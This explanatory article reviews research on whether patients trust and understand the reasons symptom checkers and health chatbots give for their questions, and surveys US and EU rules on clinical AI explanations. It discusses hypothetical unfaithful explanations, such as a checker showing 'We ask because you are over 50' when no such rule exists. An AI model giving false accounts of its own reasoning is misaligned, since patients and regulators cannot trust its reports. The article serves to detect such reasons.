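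Some viewers of the arteritis video then read that the chatbot had based its diagnosis on severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw. Others read that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the diagnosis. A third group read a counterfactual explanation, that the chatbot would have suggested migraine without the scalp and jaw pain. The remaining viewers got no explanation. All the viewers answered 12 questions about their faith in the system, willingness to rely on it, satisfaction and comprehension.

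The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust in the migraine diagnosis (P = .65) and at most a marginal difference for arteritis (P = .09). Giving no explanation did not clearly lower trust either. But fewer than 100 people on average saw each combination of disease and explanation, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

The disease had a clearer effect. For example, people who saw the list of symptoms had more faith on average when the diagnosis was arteritis than when it was migraine, although they reported understanding it less well. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that explanations matter little when people already know the disease, because they can judge for themselves whether the diagnosis fits.

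The researchers wrote these explanations with the help of a medical adviser instead of taking them from a working symptom checker, partly because a real checker might have misdiagnosed someone and would have been hard to control in an experiment. They used the same figure, 8,217 patients, for both migraine, which affects one person in seven, and arteritis, which is rare. They chose a large number because people in pilot interviews took smaller ones as a sign of a less advanced system. The counterfactual explanation described what the chatbot would have said to a different patient, but there was no working chatbot to check this against.

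In *Generative AI in healthcare*, Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026) also wrote the replies themselves. In early 2024, they had 98 people in the UK, mostly young women, read 12 imaginary exchanges between a patient and ChatGPT. ChatGPT diagnosed the patient in half of them and commented on a doctor's diagnosis in the other half. Some replies gave a reason, some said that ChatGPT was 81 percent sure, and some did neither. The table shows the average ratings for trust and intent to use, both from 1 to 5, and for perceived privacy, from 1 to 7.

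| ChatGPT's role | Explanation | Trust | Perceived privacy | Intent to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | Reason | 2.66 | 3.79 | 2.73 |
| Diagnosing | "81% sure" | 2.85 | 3.97 | 2.80 |
| Diagnosing | None | 2.85 | 4.02 | 2.94 |
| Explaining a doctor's diagnosis | Reason | 3.14 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Explaining a doctor's diagnosis | "81% sure" | 2.89 | 4.01 | 2.95 |
| Explaining a doctor's diagnosis | None | 2.75 | 3.83 | 2.81 |

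Giving a reason raised all three ratings when ChatGPT was explaining a doctor's diagnosis, but lowered them when ChatGPT made the diagnosis itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation of a diagnosis may feel intrusive because it implies deeper access to personal information.

The choice of diseases could also explain the result. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, the two replies with reasons told a 50-year-old man that he had signs of diabetes and a 19-year-old woman that she was probably pregnant. The two replies without reasons were about chickenpox and eczema. News of a pregnancy may feel more intrusive than news of eczema. To separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to show some participants the pregnancy reply without a reason and others the eczema reply with one.

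Wang and colleagues took the 81 percent figure from a study of ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical exam and used it for an infected scratch, COVID-19, psoriasis and asthma alike, so it was not calculated for any of the patients. Averaged over both roles, the replies with this figure scored highest for perceived privacy, though only narrowly.

### Why trust can't expose a false reason

Suppose two symptom checkers ask the 67-year-old whether it hurts to comb their hair, and both show the sentence "We ask because you are over 50." Checker A has a rule to ask people over 50. Checker B asks everyone with a headache, and a developer added the sentence because it sounded sensible. If researchers randomly assign patients to the two checkers and have them rate the reason, the ratings can differ only by chance, however many patients take part, because the screens are identical.

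Someone might discover the difference by trying both checkers again as a 30-year-old, but most patients enter only their own case. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, a randomised trial of a mock symptom checker with 494 participants, makes a similar point about accuracy. Its participants assessed a single case, as people normally do, so they couldn't estimate how accurate the checker was. Presenting the checker as an AI or as more human had no meaningful effect on their trust.

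A reason can affect people even when it contains no information. In an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60 percent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if the person said they were in a rush, and 93 percent if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

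In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested "placebic" explanations, which, like a placebo, have no active content. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with real explanations, placebic ones or none. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference, so it doesn't establish that the two kinds are equally convincing.

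An empty reason from a symptom checker would be "We ask this because your answer will tell us more about your symptoms." An unfaithful medical reason is harder to spot because it contains real information about a disease. A patient who reads that a sore scalp can be a sign of inflamed arteries has learned something true and may reasonably rate the explanation highly.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, surveyed 137 people in Bangladesh about AI in mobile health, which includes symptom checkers such as Ada, Symptomate and WebMD. People who had finished an undergraduate degree reported less trust (3.14 on average) than current undergraduates (3.66). Islam and colleagues suggest that finishing a degree makes people more critical, but the survey can't establish this because it compared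 different people at one time. If a company's ratings change after a redesign, the cause might therefore be a change in who is using the product.

More trust doesn't necessarily mean better decisions either. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians trusted an AI tool less when it showed how much each finding had contributed to its prediction. Their average rating was 4.62, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a simple checklist for strep throat. Anyone going by trust alone would have preferred the checklist, even though the AI tool improved accuracy, according to the study's title.

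People can also misjudge which explanations help them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 11 participants preferred explanations that highlighted the features behind an AI's prediction, often because they found them easier to take in. Seven of them made better decisions when the AI showed them similar examples instead.

### Testing what people understood

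Sun and Sundar (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Interactive Dialogue in Improving User Control*, tested participants' knowledge as well as collecting their ratings. They randomly assigned 152 people to one of three versions of a chatbot that assessed anxiety. One version let people choose which parts of the explanation to read, another displayed all of it at once, and the third gave no explanation.

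People who could choose rated the chatbot as more transparent and trusted it more. Penn State's *Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust of AI symptom checkers* reports that this interactive group also did significantly better than the group that saw everything at once on a five-question quiz about how the checker determined anxiety levels. The interactive group may simply have read more, since Sun suggests that people faced with a full page of explanation may feel overwhelmed and skip it.

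A quiz can't expose a false explanation if its answer key is based on that explanation rather than on the program, because anyone who has read the explanation carefully will get full marks. Sun and Sundar's quiz covered how the chatbot reached its result, so a high score wouldn't show that people knew why it had asked a particular question.

Asking people to predict what a program will do makes a good quiz question because researchers can run the program to find the right answer. The GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, scores each of seven answers from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. Someone who understood this scoring could predict that changing one answer from "several days" to "nearly every day" would raise a total of 9 to 11 and change the result from mild to moderate anxiety.

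Researchers could ask patients whether a 30-year-old with the same new headache would also get the question about combing. Patients who believed the sentence about being over 50 would say no. They would be right about Checker A and wrong about Checker B, even though they had given both the same trust ratings. A group that was given no reason for the combing question should also be asked to predict this, to show how often people guess correctly without help.

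Even if a reason helped patients predict correctly, that wouldn't prove it was faithful. Mayne and colleagues found in experiments on language models that explanations taken from another model kept most of their predictive value. But if a reason consistently led patients to predict wrongly, the designers would have good grounds to compare it with the program's log.

Researchers can also measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a checker gives the right advice to 80 of 100 patients, and patients follow 70 percent of the right advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice. If a new explanation raises both rates to 85 percent, 12 more patients follow good advice and three more follow bad advice. A survey would probably record higher trust, but patients would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

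*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* describes a scenario in which this distinction matters. Students played a patient with stomach trouble whose simulated AI doctor, MediBot, first suspected the parasite *Giardia*, then irritable bowel syndrome, and finally diagnosed coeliac disease. In one experiment with 113 students, three groups received written reasons for MediBot's decisions, either alone or with visuals or examples, and a fourth was a control. In an earlier experiment with a similar scenario, explanations improved satisfaction while MediBot was revising its diagnosis, but had little effect before or after. A real patient whose diagnosis kept changing might do well to consult another doctor, so researchers would need to know whether the more satisfied patients were less likely to do so.

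Patients rely on a checker's questions, unlike its advice, by assuming that it is asking about the right things. A good reason for a question could help them notice when it isn't, as with the swollen finger in Ling's study. Researchers could count how often patients volunteer an important missing fact after reading a true reason, an unfaithful one or none.

### Whether patients give fuller answers

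People often leave out details that a chatbot needs. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, cite an experiment in which language models assessed written medical scenarios accurately, but accuracy fell by more than half when laypeople acted out the same scenarios with them. Sayres and colleagues attribute the drop to people's difficulty in providing the necessary context.

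A team at Google Research developed the Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for missing details, and interviewed 33 people over three rounds while refining it. Participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. In the first round, one version had instructions to ask four to ten questions before answering.

In a later experiment, 130 US adults with a health question of their own used both the Wayfinding AI and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on. They used each for at least three minutes, in random order, without being told which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation to them and how efficiently it answered.

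The comparison tested the benefit of asking questions, not of explaining them. Like the 17 physicians who rated the GPT-4o chatbot, participants could judge whether a question seemed relevant but could not tell why the model had picked it. Layout may also account for some of the preference, because the Wayfinding AI showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, while the ordinary chatbot had a single column.

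Researchers could adapt Sayres and colleagues' design to test the effect of giving reasons. They could give every participant the Wayfinding AI, show half of them a reason with each question, and count the relevant facts in their replies. They would need to keep the questions the same for both groups at first, because having a language model write reasons can change what it asks.

None of these experiments compared what patients disclosed when they were given a reason for a question with what they disclosed when they weren't. Wang and colleagues measured perceived privacy, but their participants read about imaginary patients and revealed no symptoms of their own. A patient might still hide their drinking from a chatbot they rate as private, or answer honestly despite rating it poorly because they need help.

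Giving patients a reason for a question can produce false reports as well as true ones, so researchers need to check the answers as well as count disclosures. If more patients say they take blood thinners after reading the reason for the question, some may have remembered a prescription, while others may have mistaken a different drug for a blood thinner. Researchers could compare the answers with pharmacy records. Pain has no such record, but they could randomly vary the reason and see whether some reasons make patients' answers match a clinician's later examination less closely.

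### When to show the reason

Even a true reason for a question can make the answer less useful. In the earlier headache example, 60 percent of patients with arteritis and 10 percent of the others said their scalp was tender. Suppose the checker first explains that a sore scalp can be a sign of a disease that causes blindness, and anxious patients then press harder on their heads, raising the figures to 70 and 30 percent.

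Arteritis still has a probability of 0.2 before the question. The share of all patients who say "yes" rises from 20 to 38 percent, and the probability of arteritis after a "yes" falls from 60 to 37 percent:

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

If the developers had estimated the original percentages from patients who were not shown a reason for the question, the program would still calculate 60 percent. It would send some people to hospital because of how it had explained the question. Developers who add reasons to an existing checker may therefore need to collect new data on how patients answer.

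This is a good argument for delaying any part of a reason that names a disease or reveals which answer would be alarming. Before the patient answers, the screen could say:

> Your answer will help us decide how soon you should see a doctor. Please tell us what you normally notice when you comb your hair, without pressing on your scalp.

After the patient has answered, the checker could explain that it asked because the patient was over 50 and had a new headache. The program should save this reason when it chooses the question, so that the patient's answer can't affect the explanation. Showing a best answer so far beside each question, as the Wayfinding AI does, also reveals the program's tentative conclusion, so it could influence patients even if the questions came without reasons.

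When a question is sensitive, such as one about drug use or a past abortion, a delayed reason comes too late, because patients need to know the question's purpose and how the checker will use the answer before they decide whether to reveal the information. Delaying the reason also means that a patient can't correct a mistaken assumption until after the next answer, though in most interviews the wait would be only seconds.

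Another option is to show the reason only when the patient asks for it. Sun and Sundar found that people wanted different kinds of information, which favours giving them a choice. But a "why?" button makes it harder to study how seeing the reason affects patients' answers, because patients who tap it may be more worried, or more careful, than those who don't. Researchers should assign the button at random and compare everyone who has it, including those who never tap it, with everyone who doesn't.

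## What US and EU rules require a clinical system to explain

A patient usually can't tell whether the reason on the screen is true, so it matters whether the law makes anyone else check. The five US and EU rules that come closest to requiring such a check cover a system's recommendations, its decisions or its general design. None expressly requires a reason for an individual question.

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
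|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act exemption | Health professionals | The basis of a recommendation | In force, for developers who want the exemption |
| US "source attributes" | Users of certified health-record software | How developers built and tested a tool | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | How to interpret its output | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
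| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | People subject to an automated decision | The logic behind the decision | In force |

### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or test results, and make its recommendations to a health professional. Its developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis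 for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

The Act doesn't require developers to explain their software. They can instead accept that it is a device and follow the rules for devices.

The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption describe in plain language the software's general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and flag missing information. The FDA adds that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. Developers may meet the condition in other ways.

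In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses its purpose, its intended users and its training on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still treat the program as a device, partly because clinicians can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendations.

"Influenced" is a causal word, so a developer who listed sensible variables that had no effect would not be giving clinicians what the FDA asks for. But the guidance describes no test of whether the listed variables had any effect. It does mention usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand an explanation but not that the explanation is faithful. The 17 physicians' ratings of the GPT-4o chatbot have the same limitation.

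In two places, the guidance comes close to covering questions. It recommends that developers identify the information the software needs and explain why that information is relevant. For the headache tool, this might be a note that a sore scalp can be a sign of giant cell arteritis. The note would give the question's medical purpose, but it would be the same for every patient, so it wouldn't explain why the software asked this particular patient.

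The other place is where a recommendation is itself a request for information. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exemption include a program that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives the clinician a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. If such a program advised the 67-year-old's doctor to order a blood test for inflammation before a brain scan, the developer would have to let the doctor review the basis for that advice to keep the exemption. In a similar example about cancer drugs, the developer also provides "the basis of the prioritization", which is a reason for ranking one option above another. The doctor might therefore learn why the software put the blood test first without the patient learning why it asked about combing.

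### The same software in a patient's hands

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. According to the FDA, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, no matter how well it explains those recommendations.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on many simple symptom checkers, even though patients use them directly, because they pose a lower risk to the public. Its published list of such software includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a professional, and programs that use a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility. Neither entry requires the program to explain its questions. The FDA's policy of not enforcing device requirements on these programs therefore doesn't depend on whether they explain their questions or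 whether the explanations are true.

It is less clear where a chatbot belongs, since it may make up its questions as it goes rather than follow a checklist or questionnaire. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, and how to evaluate them before and after they go on sale. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed scale with two dimensions: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The discussion paper also suggests that patient-facing functions may need stronger controls, because patients may not know enough to recognise an error.

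It isn't clear how that scale would apply to questions. Asking about combing unnecessarily does little harm, but failing to ask might mean missing arteritis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the paper changes no rules for now. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

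### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Separate US rules apply to the software that hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but providers need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these attributes, which include who built the tool, who paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will maintain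 it.

These requirements are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, to take effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source attribute, both for predictive tools and for tools based on published evidence. The rule also removes the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC finalised these changes even though it abandoned many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

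Developers may still have to disclose some of the same information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, applicable FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A hospital that wants the 31 facts after December may have to negotiate for them.

Even while they were in force, the source attributes had little relevance to the headache interview. They applied to tools inside certified record systems, so they would not normally have covered an app that a patient downloads at home. If a hospital's record system included a tool that estimated the risk of arteritis, a doctor could have learned from the attributes whether its developer had tested it on people in their sixties, but not why this patient's risk came out high or why the tool needed information about their scalp.

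### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Medical software can be high-risk either because it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body under EU device law, or because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that offers a symptom checker could therefore be a deployer, but a patient who answers its questions at home is not. The provider must give deployers instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable,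 any features that help to explain its output.

A question might count as output. The Act defines an AI system partly by the outputs it generates, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A chatbot's question, such as "Does your scalp hurt when you comb your hair?", is arguably content. On this reading, the hospital would need enough information to interpret the question. But Article 13 would still not require a reason for each question, and the hospital would not have to pass the information on to the patient.

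Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer makes the decision on the basis of the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

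Suppose an emergency department relied on triage software when it made the 67-year-old wait six hours, and the patient believed the delay had damaged their sight. The hospital might have to explain that the software rated the patient non-urgent and that a nurse followed the rating. It could probably do so without mentioning why the software asked about combing. Article 86 also covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes a symptom checker that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

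Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must show that it meets the Act's requirements. But neither article sets a test for whether an explanation matches what the system did.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley), also changed the dates for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, including medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay covers most obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Article 13 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

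Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, which suggests that the right already exists. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the law has postponed the rules for those systems. A patient who tried to use Article 86 before December 2027 might well be told that it does not apply yet.

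### The procedure "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found they could not afford it.

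The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula, which the customer might not understand, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of claim a counterfactual test can check.

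The words "actually applied" rule out a post-hoc rationale that merely sounds reasonable. Under the judgment, if a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official could then compare the explanation with the procedure, but only once there is a dispute.

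The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Asking a patient about a sore scalp hardly fits that description. Advice to stay at home may not either, since the patient can ignore it. The patient would have a stronger case if a clinic's software refused them a same-day appointment without human involvement.

In that situation, the choice of questions could matter. Suppose the clinic's software asks only patients over 50 with a new headache whether their scalp is sore, and gives a same-day appointment to those who say "yes". A 49-year-old with a new headache and a sore scalp never sees the question and is refused a same-day appointment. An explanation that listed only the patient's answers would leave out the age rule, which changed the result. The patient could reasonably argue that the rule is part of the procedure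 the software applied to their data. If that argument succeeded, patients would have an indirect right to learn why the software did not ask a question, as part of the explanation of a refusal.

It would also come late. The GDPR normally gives an organisation up to a month to reply, long after the interview has ended.

### Complete documents and a false reason

The argument for documentation is that it can give people information an on-screen explanation can't. For example, "We ask because you are over 50" would not reveal that the developer tested the program only on patients under 40. A hospital can also use the documents to compare products before buying one, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the US health department argued when it introduced the source attributes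 that a consistent set of information would let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe.

ONC later proposed removing the documents, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation, according to Reed Smith. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

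A system can have excellent documentation and still give patients a false reason for a question. Checker B, from the earlier comparison, asks everyone with a headache about combing but displays "We ask because you are over 50." Its developer could truthfully report who built it, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how accurate its advice is. None of the source attributes in Nonalgorithmic's summary covers the reason displayed beside a question. Checker A, which does use the age rule, could have almost identical documentation.

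More specific documents would help. If Checker B's developer had to describe how the program selects its questions, a careful reader could notice that the description contradicts the reasons shown on screen. A regulator could also require developers to record where each displayed reason comes from, and to submit the results of counterfactual tests on a sample of questions after each update.
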